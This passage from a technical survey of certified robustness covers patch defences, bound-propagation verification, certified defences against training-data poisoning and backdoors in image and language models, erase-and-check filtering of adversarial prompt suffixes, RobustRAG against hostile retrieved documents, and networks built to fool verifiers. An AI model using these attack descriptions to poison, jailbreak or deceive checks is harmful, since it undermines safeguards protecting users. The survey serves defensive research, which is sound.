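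Structural defences also exist for detectors. *PatchDEMUX* lists object detection among the tasks that have certified patch defences. Masking can guarantee that an attacker can't make an object vanish. If the detector finds a pedestrian in every masked copy of a picture, it will still find the pedestrian in at least one copy after an attack, because one of the masks covers the sticker. The defence therefore keeps any object that appears in at least one copy. This doesn't stop an attacker from adding false objects, because the sticker remains visible in the other copies.

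Segmentation assigns a label to every pixel. Demasked smoothing, a defence from 2022, makes several copies of the picture with different parts hidden, uses a second network to fill in the gaps, and segments each completed copy. A vote over the copies then decides each pixel's label, and a sticker can affect only the copies in which some of it was visible. The certificate covers only some pixels, so the natural measure is the share it covers. Bound propagation needs one output condition per pixel for segmentation, and at least one tool in the competition, NNV, accepts segmentation networks.

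### A complete specification: aircraft on a collision course

Many uses of bound propagation involve no attacker. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified an early prototype made up of 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLUs. The system picks a network based on its previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose safe vertical separation. That network scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, weak left turn, strong left turn, weak right turn and strong right turn), and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

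Katz and colleagues' third property concerns an aircraft that is directly ahead and approaching. The input set is a box with five sides:

| Input | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the other aircraft | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Its direction from one's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians, or 3.4° either side of straight ahead |
| Its heading relative to one's own | 3.10 to 3.14 radians, or within 2.4° of head-on |
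| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Its speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second |

At these speeds, the aircraft would pass each other in less than a second. The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A counterexample is therefore a point in the box at which

clear ≤ weak left, clear ≤ weak right, clear ≤ strong left and clear ≤ strong right.

If a verifier can show that, for example, "strong left" scores below "clear of conflict" throughout the box, the proof is finished. More often, one turn scores lower than "clear of conflict" in some parts of the box and another turn does in other parts, so the verifier has to split the box and treat the parts separately. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original proofs of the ten ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

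The property doesn't specify which turn to make or whether the turn would avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues also did not require it of the three networks used when the last advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay separated in height for at least another minute.

Votes cannot express this property. There is no original input whose label the system has to preserve, since every point in the box is an ordinary situation and four of the five answers are acceptable. All five inputs can vary at once, so a vote based on any of them can change. Votes at tested points also do not determine the answers between them, so a different network could give the same answers at every tested point and still advise "clear of conflict" elsewhere in the box. A grid of test points could cover the whole box only if there were a limit on how fast the scores can change, as in a Lipschitz network.

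A designer could instead add a rule that overrides the network and forbids "clear of conflict" inside the box. The rule would work for any weights and need no verifier, so it is a serious alternative when engineers can list the dangerous situations in advance. It would not show that the network behaves sensibly just outside the box.

### Stability, power grids and monotonicity

Stability proofs for controllers are another case. A Lyapunov function V measures how far a system is from its target state, and if V falls at every step, the system settles there. The verifier joins three calculations into one network: the controller chooses an action, a model of the physics gives the next state, and V measures it. The requirement is

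V(next state) < V(current state)

over a region of states. Kaulen and colleagues describe such a benchmark for a small drone, with regions of the form c₁ < V(x) < c₂. A region like this is a ring and not a box, but a verifier can search a box around it and reject counterexamples outside the ring. The model of the physics is itself a small ReLU network, trained to imitate the drone. A proof therefore applies to the imitation, and engineers have to bound the remaining difference some other way.

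The power-grid benchmark uses a network that predicts how much each generator should produce for a given demand. The verifier has to show that, for small changes in demand, the predictions never break the grid's limits by more than a tolerance. The four types of limit cover power balance, the flow through each line, each generator's output, and voltage. Some involve sines, cosines and squares, which the older version of VNN-LIB could not express, so the benchmark makes the violation an output of the network and the property a simple inequality on that output.

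The same trick extends bound propagation to almost any property that a network can compute. But each sine or product inside the network needs its own relaxation, so the property becomes easier to specify but harder to bound. The changes in demand in the power benchmark also do not exactly follow physical laws.

Monotonicity is a requirement on pairs of inputs. A database may use a network to estimate how many rows a query will return, and a broader query should never get a lower estimate. Checking this requires two copies of the network and a bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose the network doubles its input, and the two inputs are x and x + d, with x and d each between 0 and 1. The outputs differ by 2d, which is never negative. Separate intervals for the two outputs are 0 to 2 and 0 to 4, which allow a difference of −2. Linear bounds in x and d give the exact difference.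 Ladner and colleagues list new benchmarks in 2026 for monotonicity in ACAS Xu and for adaptive cruise control, both written only in the new version of the language.

Here too, the network's design can sometimes make a separate proof unnecessary. A ReLU network whose weights, excluding biases, are all nonnegative is monotonic whatever their values. As with orthogonal layers, this restriction may reduce accuracy, and it does not involve voting.

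### Claims about a network's internals

Access to hidden layers makes it possible to certify statements about how a network works. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine how much each word draws on the others. For each word, a head assigns weights that add up to 1. Researchers often describe what a head does based on its weights on example sentences. The paper examines whether the description still holds when every number in the words' internal representations can change by up to ε.

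One of Zhang and colleagues' properties is that the word with the largest weight stays the same. Suppose bounds show that the first word's weight lies between 0.5 and 0.7, the second's between 0.3 and 0.5, and the third's between 0.2 and 0.4. The intervals alone allow the first two to tie at 0.5. But the weights add up to 1 and the third is at least 0.2, so if the first is 0.5, the second can be at most 0.3. The first word's weight is therefore always the largest, by at least 0.2. Zhang and colleagues keep the constraint on the sum throughout the calculation, using sets with curved boundaries instead of boxes.

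They tested two heads in the first layer of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Earlier research had labelled both "duplicate-token heads" because they attend to an earlier copy of a repeated word. On 60 sentences with a repeated name, one head did this in all 60 and the other in 36. With ε = 0.0005, the largest attention weight provably stayed on the same word in all 60 sentences for the first head, but in only one for the second. The two heads therefore differ greatly in stability, even though they share a label.

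These neighbourhoods are tiny. An ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is, by the researchers' calibration, 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different word, and even the stable head failed at 0.002. The results for the first layer are proofs. For deeper layers, the method estimates part of its error by sampling and multiplies the estimate by a safety factor. No attack in 450 tests contradicted the results, but the estimate can miss the worst case, so the deeper-layer results are weaker than a sound verifier's certificates.

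A vote theorem cannot express such claims, because it holds for any base classifier and so contains no information about what happens inside one.

### Threats and properties compared

The structural column's entries for different kinds of output assume a patch attack. "Loose" means a verifier can describe the problem but often cannot prove a property even when it is true.

| Threat or property | Votes, features or masks | Bound propagation |
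|---|---|---|
| One patch | Expressible: it reaches a known number of votes | Expressible but loose: the pixels under it range from black to white |
| Several patches | Expressible but loose: together they soon reach half the votes | Expressible but loose: the number of boxes multiplies |
| Patch of unknown size | Expressible with votes, up to a size set by the lead; masks need a size in advance | Expressible but loose: larger sizes need new, wider boxes |
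| A few pixels anywhere | Expressible: most small ablations miss them | Expressible but loose: there are too many sets of pixels to list |
| l-infinity change | Not expressible: it reaches every vote | Expressible: the set is a box, though bounds loosen in large networks |
| l2 change | Not expressible: it can reach every vote | Expressible but loose: boxes fit balls badly, and tilted sets help |
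| Brightness | Not expressible by counting: every vote changes | Expressible: one parameter with a linear effect |
| Rotation, zoom, camera movement | Not expressible by counting: nearly every vote changes | Expressible but loose: the range needs many small pieces |
| Several labels | Expressible: one yes-or-no certificate per label | Expressible: one inequality per label |
| Top-k list | Expressible with votes; not with double-masking, which needs the true label in first place | Expressible but loose: separate comparisons overestimate the attacker |
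| Object detection | Expressible for vanishing objects; masking does not stop invented ones | Expressible but loose: the tested detector is greatly simplified |
| Segmentation | Expressible: one vote per pixel | Expressible but loose: thousands of output conditions on a deep network |
| Collision avoidance | Not expressible: all inputs vary and there is no label to preserve | Expressible: a box and four inequalities |
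| Lyapunov stability, power-grid limits | Not expressible: the requirement covers a region of states | Expressible but loose: the physics adds nonlinear steps to relax |
| Monotonicity | Not expressible: it compares two inputs | Expressible: two copies of the network, with linear bounds on the difference |
| Behaviour of an attention head | Not expressible: the theorem ignores the network's interior | Expressible but loose: proofs cover tiny changes in the first layer |

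## Poisoned training data and hostile text

A vote theorem requires only a limit on how many votes the attacker can affect, so the votes can come from models trained on different data as well as from different parts of a picture. This offers a defence against poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training examples instead of the input so that the trained model makes mistakes even on clean pictures.

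### One vote for each part of the training data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts that share no examples, train one model on each part, and output the label that most models choose. A hash function assigns each example to a part by turning it into a number. For images, this number is the remainder when the sum of the pixel values is divided by k. It depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example leaves the others in place and affects only one model. If the defence assigned examples to parts in turn, deleting the first would shift the rest and could change every model. Training also has to be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

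If n counts the votes, label c remains the output after any r insertions and deletions, provided that

r ≤ (n(c) − n(c′) − t) / 2

for every other label c′, where t is 1 if c′ would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 900 of 1,200 models label a digit "8" and 200 label it "3", which wins ties. The right-hand side is 349.5, so the certificate covers 349 changes, after which "8" still leads by 551 to 549. Altering an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the altered version may join a different part. The same certificate therefore covers 174 altered examples, however drastic the alterations.

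The guarantee here holds for any repeatable training algorithm, just as the guarantee in the image theorem held for any weights. The table shows results with a small convolutional network. The median certificate is the number of insertions and deletions at which half of the test pictures are still correctly classified and certified.

| Data set | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
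|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Models can learn to classify digits well enough from 50 examples, but they need more for photographs. Splitting the CIFAR-10 training set into 250 parts instead of 50 raises the largest possible certificate from about 25 changes to about 125, but the median certificate falls because models trained on 200 photographs disagree too often.

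A second version of the defence suggests that the shortage of data is the main problem. It assumes the attacker can change only labels, so every model can learn visual features from all the pictures and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each model gets 50 labels, the vote is 89.0% accurate, and the median certificate covers 392 changed labels.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by training several models on each example in a structured way. Vote certificates can also cover backdoors, where poisoned data teaches the model to react to a trigger that the attacker later adds to the input. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), this holds only if the trigger does not work on models trained on clean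 data. An adversarial sticker would not meet this condition because it can fool models trained on clean data.

### Bounds on every weight that poisoning could produce

Bound propagation can follow the poison through training itself. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, train a single model in the usual way and keep a range for each weight that contains every value poisoned data could have given it. All ranges start with zero width. For each batch of examples, the method does the following:

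1. It bounds each example's gradient, the direction in which that example pushes the weights, over all weights in the current ranges.
2. It bounds the gradient again on the assumption that the attacker has also altered this example.
3. For each weight, it picks the n examples whose alteration could do the most damage and adds up the bounds.
4. It moves both ends of the weight's range by the worst possible update.

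After training, the verifier bounds the scores for a test input over all weights in the final ranges. If the same label always scores highest, no permitted poisoning could have changed the prediction for that input.

A model with one weight w shows the main difficulty. The model predicts w for every input and trains on a batch of four examples, all labeled 1. Each example's gradient is w minus its label, and each step subtracts half the average gradient from w. The attacker may lower one label to anything between 0 and 1. Starting from w = 0, the first step gives 0.5 with clean data and 0.375 with the worst poisoning, and interval arithmetic finds this range exactly. After the second step, the true range is 0.5625 to 0.75, but interval arithmetic gives 0.5 to 0.8125 because it combines the lowest w with a gradient that only the highest w would produce. After ten steps, the computed range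 is about 14 wide, while the true range is never wider than 0.25.

In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) identify this as a general flaw of interval arithmetic, which can only widen the ranges, even when training pulls the weights together. Their method instead uses an optimization solver to find the exact smallest and largest value of each weight after every step, and carries only these ranges into the next step. In the one-weight example, this recovers the true range.

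The gain in precision is clear on small problems. Lorenz and colleagues let the attacker change every training example slightly. On Two-Moons, an artificial data set of two interleaving half-circles, with changes limited to 0.01 per value, their solver-based method certified 81.4% of test points. *FullCert* (2024), an interval method that can also cover altered test inputs, certified 71.5%. For a two-layer network that diagnoses breast cancer, the figures at the same limit were 51% and 38%. But the solver must solve two optimization problems for each weight at each step, and each can branch many times. With batches of 100 and a limit of 0.1, it explored 174,552 branches in the first two steps.

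Treating all of training as one exact problem is even harder. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) did this for a single linear layer trained on 100 points. Within an hour per case, the solver could prove which attack was worst only when fewer than six labels were changed. The earlier bounding methods certified 0% accuracy in all of the paper's experiments.

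Intervals do work for larger networks if training is short and the batches are large, because large batches dilute the poison. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a small convolutional network on retinal scans, in batches of 6,000. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. They also computed bounds for the fully connected layers of a network that steers a car. Computing the bounds usually took less than twice as long as ordinary training.

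### Which attacks each method covers

Only one direct comparison exists, for changed labels on MNIST. Sosnin and colleagues reduced each digit to 32 numbers, which is safe because this attacker cannot alter the pictures, and compared their bounds with Levine and Feizi's published results for 3,000 models. The vote gave stronger guarantees at every number of changed labels. The bounds were far quicker to compute, as Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, point out: a few seconds compared with about 20 hours. (Levine and Feizi's own timings for the label-only version imply about eight hours on one graphics card, plus the time to learn the shared features, and the models can train in parallel.)

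For other attacks, the choice depends on how the attacker spreads the changes. Partitioning covers inserted, deleted and arbitrarily altered examples, as long as there are few of them. If the attacker can change every example slightly, every part of the training data is altered and any vote could change. Bound propagation can handle this case. It can also handle a few arbitrary insertions or deletions, but then developers have to clip the gradients during training, since otherwise a single inserted example could change the weights by any amount. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, deletions gave the tightest bounds and arbitrary replacements the loosest.

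Bounds can also describe errors that no attacker caused. Lorenz and colleagues trained a classifier on 714 answers to a health survey and asked whether its predictions would change if people had overstated their mental health by one grade. For 91.5% of test cases, the prediction provably stayed the same. The classifier was only 56.3% accurate, so many of these unchanged predictions were wrong.

### Votes on generated text

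Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* why a vote on one token therefore certifies little. A certificate for the fifth token assumes that the first four stay the same. If poisoning changes the first, all the models continue from a different beginning, and the old vote counts no longer apply.

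The remedy is to certify each position in turn and take the smallest certificate. An attack below that size cannot change the first token, so the models vote on the second token in the same context as they would without the attack, and the same reasoning applies to each later token. This guarantees identical wording, but it is often enough to rule out harmful changes, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, while allowing harmless ones, such as opening a reply with "To" instead of "You".

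Ghitu and Wicker's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, certifies that poisoning cannot produce a particular harmful output. For example, suppose 20 models vote on the first word of a reply to a dangerous request, and nine choose "Sorry", eight choose "I", one chooses "Sure" and two choose other words. Changing one vote is enough to replace "Sorry" with "I", but to make "Sure" win, the attacker has to overtake both leaders. After four votes move to "Sure", it has five and at least one of the leaders still has seven. Five moves can produce a three-way tie at six, and six can win outright. The method can therefore certify that no four changed votes will make the reply start with "Sure". For a longer harmful phrase, it checks whether poisoning could add the next token when the reply already contains the beginning of the phrase.

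Ghitu and Wicker's printed formula for this calculation appears to contain an error. It includes the votes that the target already had, so it overstates the certificate whenever the target started with any. If the leader has 12 votes and the target has eight, three changes are enough, but the formula gives at least eight. Their results for harmful outputs are reliable only if those outputs started with few votes, or if the code differs from the printed formula.

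Their largest test used an assistant that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a language model with a billion weights on each. The median certificate against calling a wrong tool was 249 changed examples, out of a maximum of 250. The models' vote was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics card took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this up to six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

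Ghitu and Wicker also tested longer replies with three models of one to four billion weights, each fine-tuned on 20 parts of a dataset of human preferences between replies. The table shows the average number of tokens they could certify, as a range across the three models.

| Changed examples | Wording stays identical | Harmful reply blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 to 6.3 tokens | 20.5 to 25.4 tokens |
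| 5 | 1.3 to 2.1 tokens | 18.5 to 21.8 tokens |
| 9 | 0.3 to 0.5 tokens | 8.2 to 9.2 tokens |

Voting can help even when it provides no certificate. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, more than any certificate from 20 votes could cover. An attack meant to elicit mentions of Tesla succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the vote.

### Changed words and hostile prompts

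Instead of poisoning the training data, an attacker can change the text that a model reads. For word substitutions, a verifier can list the permitted synonyms at each position. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, so the verifier draws a box around the lists for the permitted words and propagates it through the network as it would a range of pixel values. If each word of a 20-word sentence has five synonyms, a single calculation covers about 4 × 10¹⁵ sentences, including those in which every word has changed, which a vote over parts of the sentence could not certify.

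The box also contains many points that don't represent any word. Zhang and colleagues' proofs for attention heads in GPT-2's first layer covered only changes far smaller than a word substitution, so certifying a complete language model against synonyms would require much larger boxes and many more layers.

Structural defences avoid this by treating the language model as a black box. Erase-and-check, the method in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), protects a safety filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. Attackers can often fool such a filter by adding a string of odd-looking tokens to a harmful request. The defence therefore runs the filter on the full prompt and on versions with tokens erased, and rejects the prompt if any version is labelled harmful. To protect against an added ending of up to 20 tokens, it erases the last token, then the last two, and so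 on up to 20. One of the 21 versions checked is the original request, so if the filter labels that request harmful, no such ending can get it through.

As with PatchCleanser's masks, one copy is certain to be free of the attack, and the proof holds for any filter. The certified detection rate equals the filter's detection rate on harmful requests without an attack, so measuring it doesn't require simulating attacks. The filter can be as large as Llama 2, whose smallest version has seven billion weights. But the guarantee applies only to added tokens, so rewording the request could still fool the filter.

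The disadvantages are running time and false alarms. If the attacker can insert three tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the defense has to check 166,751 versions. Each check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check and independent errors, 21 checks would reject 10% of harmless prompts. Errors on such similar texts are not independent, so the true figure would be lower. Still, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* reports that accuracy on safe prompts falls as the erased length grows, especially with Llama 2.

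### Hostile documents

Many assistants look up documents and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. If the model reads them all together, one hostile document can influence the whole answer. RobustRAG, a 2024 defence whose designers include Xiang and Mittal of PatchCleanser, has the model answer from each document separately. Ghitu and Wicker describe two versions. One collects the keywords that appear in many of these answers and has the model write a final answer from them. The other averages the model's next-token probabilities across the documents and writes a token only if its average is well above that of every other token.

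In the keyword version, suppose the system retrieves ten documents, keeps keywords that appear in at least four answers, and faces an attacker who can replace two documents. The attacker can change each keyword's count by at most two, so a keyword in six or more answers always stays, and a keyword in at most one answer is always left out. The rest may or may not stay, so the verifier has to run the last step for every combination of them. With five uncertain keywords, that means 32 final answers, all of which have to be correct. The language model can be of any size, but it can no longer combine facts from different documents when it writes the separate answers.

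### Is the attacker limited to a few items?

Each of these vote certificates assumes that the attacker controls only a few items. This assumption is easier to justify for a sticker than for text, because a larger sticker is easier to notice, while publishing a hundred web pages takes hardly more effort than publishing one. The attacker can also write the pages so that the search step picks them first. Si and Zhang (2026), in *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example*, cite an attack on document retrieval that succeeded 90% of the time with five malicious texts. If a system retrieves ten documents and five are hostile, no vote can be certified.

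The problem is less serious for a fine-tuning set that a company collected itself. Ghitu and Wicker cite an attack that needed to corrupt only 0.01% of the training data. In their set of 50,000 examples, that would be five, far below the median certificate of 249. In a collection of a billion web pages, it would be 100,000, and certifying against the attack would take more than 200,000 models.

A defender could make the assumption more realistic by counting sources instead of items. If all pages from one website went into the same part, the site's owner could change only one vote, however many pages they wrote. The certificate would then hold against up to a certain number of hostile websites. Attackers can register many sites too, but well-established ones are harder to obtain.

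Small collections have a different weakness. Si and Zhang studied programs that infer a spreadsheet formula from a few examples. They split the examples into groups, inferred a formula from each group and took a vote. On a public benchmark, the leading formula was typically ahead by about one vote, so the certificates covered almost no changes to the examples. An attacker who knew the groups reduced accuracy to zero.

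Their work also shows that a hidden connection between the parts can easily invalidate the count. If the system builds a shared vocabulary from all the examples, one corrupted example can alter several votes. Levine and Feizi had to correct a similar flaw in the training code they adapted, because it used averages from the whole training set to adjust the pictures in every part.

### When a model cannot be retrained many times

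Partitioning does not multiply training computation, because each model trains only on its own share of the data. Ghitu and Wicker trained either one model for 5,000 steps or 20 models for 250 steps each. The drawbacks are that each model learns from less data and that all of the models have to run for every answer.

For large language models, developers can reduce the first drawback by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model on each part of the data, as in the tool-calling test. The certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data, because poison in the pre-training data would reach all 500 votes.

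*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned examples at most proportional to N/n. If this is true, partitioning is within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learner. Further large gains would then have to come from models that learn from fewer examples rather than from cleverer counting.

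Two experiments would show how useful partitioning is in practice. The first would split pre-training collections of increasing size into 5, 20 and 100 parts, then measure the vote's accuracy and the winning answer's lead over the runner-up. If a fixed number of examples per part is enough to train a useful model, the certificates will cover more poisoned examples as the collection grows, but if useful models need ever more data, partitioning will remain a defence for fine-tuning. The second experiment would fine-tune the same pre-trained model on the same examples and certify it against the same poisoning with two methods, voting and bounds on the last layers. If the bounds matched the votes at equal accuracy, there would be little reason to run hundreds of models for each answer.

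## What each certificate assumes, and what it says about a deployed model

Every certificate is a theorem that holds only under certain conditions, and developers can break those conditions without noticing, as with the shared vocabulary in Si and Zhang's spreadsheet example. The two kinds of certificate for image classifiers depend on different conditions.

| Assumption about | Votes, features or masks | Bound propagation |
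|---|---|---|
| The attack | There are no more patches than planned, and none is larger | All changes stay inside the analysed box or ball |
| The deployed system | It combines the copies or features as the proof describes | It uses the weights that the verifier analysed |
| The arithmetic | The same visible pixels always produce the same vote | The network's rounding stays within the computed ranges |
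| The software | Hidden pixels have no influence on a vote | The verifier has no bugs |

If a sticker is slightly larger than planned, masking fails more abruptly than voting. PatchCleanser's masks in the earlier example are 64 pixels wide, start 33 pixels apart and cover every 32-pixel patch. A 33-pixel patch that starts one pixel before a mask sticks out of that mask on the left and out of the previous one on the right, so the proof no longer applies. With strip voting, an extra pixel of width lets the sticker affect only one more vote. The designer also has to measure the sticker in the image the network receives. If software shrinks the camera's picture first, each new pixel mixes several old ones, so the sticker's influence spreads slightly past its edges.

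### Leaks from hidden pixels

Strip voting requires that a strip's label depend only on the pixels in that strip. Suppose a developer subtracts each picture's average brightness before cutting it into strips. A 5 by 5 sticker covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so turning its pixels from black to white raises the average by about six steps out of 255. The subtraction then makes the 24 strips that the sticker doesn't touch about six steps darker. The sticker can now influence all 32 votes, so the count of eight is wrong. Subtracting a fixed average calculated from the training set avoids the problem.

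Batch normalization can cause a similar leak. During training, many convolutional networks rescale their internal values using the mean and spread of the current batch of pictures, and they switch to stored values afterwards. If a developer forgets to switch and classifies all 32 strips as one batch, the eight strips that contain part of the sticker change the mean used to rescale the other 24.

Defences that mask features instead of pixels have to keep the sticker's influence from spreading before they apply the mask. In an ordinary vision transformer, where all tokens exchange information, a sticker on one token can corrupt all 196 in the first layer. Xiang and colleagues therefore let tokens in the first part of PatchCURE exchange information only within small groups. In one version, each group is a column of tokens 16 pixels wide. A sticker 32 pixels wide can overlap at most three of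 the 14 columns, so at least 11 stay clean. This restriction lowers accuracy somewhat. Without any defence, a transformer that uses it in every layer classifies 77.4% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 83.7% for the ordinary one.

Developers can test for leaks by changing only the hidden pixels and checking that the output stays identical to the last digit. Any difference reveals a leak, but finding no difference does not prove that there are no leaks.

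### Which system has the certificate

A structural certificate covers the whole defence, including the masked copies or strips and the rule that combines them. The base network has no certificate of its own. *MRCert*, by Zhou and colleagues, reports a test in which 16-pixel patches on 500 ImageNet pictures reduced the base network's accuracy to 14.6%. PatchCURE, using the same network, still classified 67.6% of the patched pictures correctly. With 32-pixel patches, the figures were 0% and 62.2%. A developer who skips the masked copies to save time, or reuses the weights in another product, therefore loses the protection.

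Bound propagation certifies the network that gives the answer, but only with the weights the verifier analysed. In the earlier two-pixel example, the worst attack leaves a gap of 0.5. If further training changes the weight on h₂ from −4 to −4.3, the worst gap becomes −0.1 and an attack succeeds. The gap on the unaltered image stays at 8.5, so an ordinary accuracy test would show nothing unusual. Compressing a network by storing its weights with fewer digits can have the same effect. The developer has to run the verifier again after every such change, or use one that allows the weights to vary within a range. Ladner and colleagues report that the latest version of NNV can do this.

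### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers usually prove statements about exact real numbers. Computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000 and ten fours. If it adds the fours first, it gets 40 and then 1,040. If it starts with 1,000 and adds the fours one at a time, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time and ends with 1,000.

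Hardware commonly keeps about seven or 16 significant digits of each number, but one neuron may add thousands of products. Graphics processors split these sums into parts, and the order of addition can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of pictures processed at once.

Careful verifiers round lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that their ranges always contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that this rounding does not make them sound for a deployed network. In the example, a verifier that adds the fours first never rounds, so its range contains only 1,040. A deployed network that starts with 1,000 produces a value outside that range.

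To show the consequences, Szász and colleagues modified a digit classifier so that it worked normally under some arithmetic conditions and gave wrong labels under others. The behavior of two versions depended on numerical precision, and each had 98.11% accuracy at one precision and 0.11% at the other. The behavior of three more depended on the order of additions. Of eight combinations of software library, processor and batch size, five triggered the first of these three, one triggered the second and none triggered the third.

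They then ran eight verifiers, including beta-CROWN, in ten configurations on 100 digits. All ten configurations missed the fault that depended on precision. Among the faults that depended on order, all ten caught the first, six missed the second, and all ten missed the third. The result for the third is weaker evidence about practice, because no tested environment triggered that fault.

Szász and colleagues built these networks to deceive verifiers, so the results do not show how often rounding invalidates certificates for ordinary networks. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are usually far smaller than a proven gap of, say, 0.3. But Jia and Rinard had already shown in 2021 that a search could find inputs to an ordinary trained network that a complete verifier wrongly declared robust. Another 2021 attack, by Zombori and colleagues, exploited numerical errors in the optimization solvers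 that some verifiers use. The danger is greatest when the user doesn't trust the network's supplier, who may have designed it to deceive the verifier.

Bound propagation can be sound for a deployed network if the order of operations is fixed and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding rules. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover every possible order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have a known limit, as a possible alternative.

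At the annual verification competition in 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools a second time, accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth. The additional counterexamples contradicted 19 more claimed proofs from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and two from PyRAT, but none from alpha-beta-CROWN.

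Those tools may still have been right, because a tolerance can make a true property appear false. In 2026, the organizers replayed all counterexamples in one fixed software version and no longer let near misses count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle what is true in borderline cases.

### Bugs in the verifier

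A false proof is hard to notice when no other tool can solve the same case. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides networks trained to have counterexamples that standard attacks miss. If a verifier reports a proof of robustness where such a counterexample exists, the proof is false. The benchmark revealed bugs in leading verifiers.

In the 2025 competition's version, every case had a counterexample, so any claimed proof was suspect. The 2026 version had 60 cases and apparently included some true properties, since five tools each received credit for 14 proofs. Alpha-beta-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight. A penalty can mean either a false proof or a reported violation without a valid counterexample, which would not produce a false certificate. The published totals do not separate the two.

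For most other benchmarks, nobody knows the right answers in advance. The competition accepts a claimed proof unless another tool supplies a valid counterexample, so wrong claims can go undetected. SobolBox searches for violations by sampling and optimization, and if it finds none, it may report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet in 2026 the tool received full marks on two benchmarks with 92 cases in total.

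On the small vision transformers, ACT, which came tenth of 13 tools overall, claimed proofs for all 200 pictures, while alpha-beta-CROWN, the overall winner, claimed 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its result may come from a much better method for transformers or from a bug.

Checkable proofs would resolve such cases. The verifier would output each step of its argument and a much smaller program would check it, so users would have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. They would also help users judge verifiers such as Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Vibecheck came second in 2026 without a penalty, but that only means nobody refuted its answers.

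### Which of these failures can reach a vote count

Most implementation errors cannot affect the counting of votes. Votes are whole numbers, so adding 32 of them involves no rounding, and the counting code is short enough to check by hand. The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one with bugs or rounding errors. It also holds for a network built to misbehave on certain hardware, provided that the verifier counts the votes on that hardware. Even if most of the labels are wrong, a sticker cannot overturn a large enough lead in the vote.

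However, the votes must be repeatable, because the proof assumes that the 24 strips outside the sticker's reach get the same labels before and after the attack. If the order of additions varies between runs, a strip whose two best labels have almost equal scores may change its vote without any attack. In the stop-sign example, "stop" still leads by 18 to 14 after the worst attack. One such change would leave it ahead by 17 to 15, but two would produce a tie. Developers can keep the order of operations constant or count nearly tied votes as lost. Double-masking is more sensitive to such changes, because a single changed label can break the agreement it requires.

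Rounding can directly affect structural defences that add scores instead of votes. PatchGuard's proof relies on the attacker's score cancelling when the defence removes the highest-scoring window. Suppose the code adds all the scores for "stop" and then subtracts that window's score, again keeping only three digits. If the clean features contribute 4 and the attacker raises the score inside the window to 1,000, the total rounds to 1,000 and the subtraction leaves zero, so the clean evidence for "stop" is lost. Adding only the scores outside the removed window avoids this.

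### Certificates for pictures that may already be attacked

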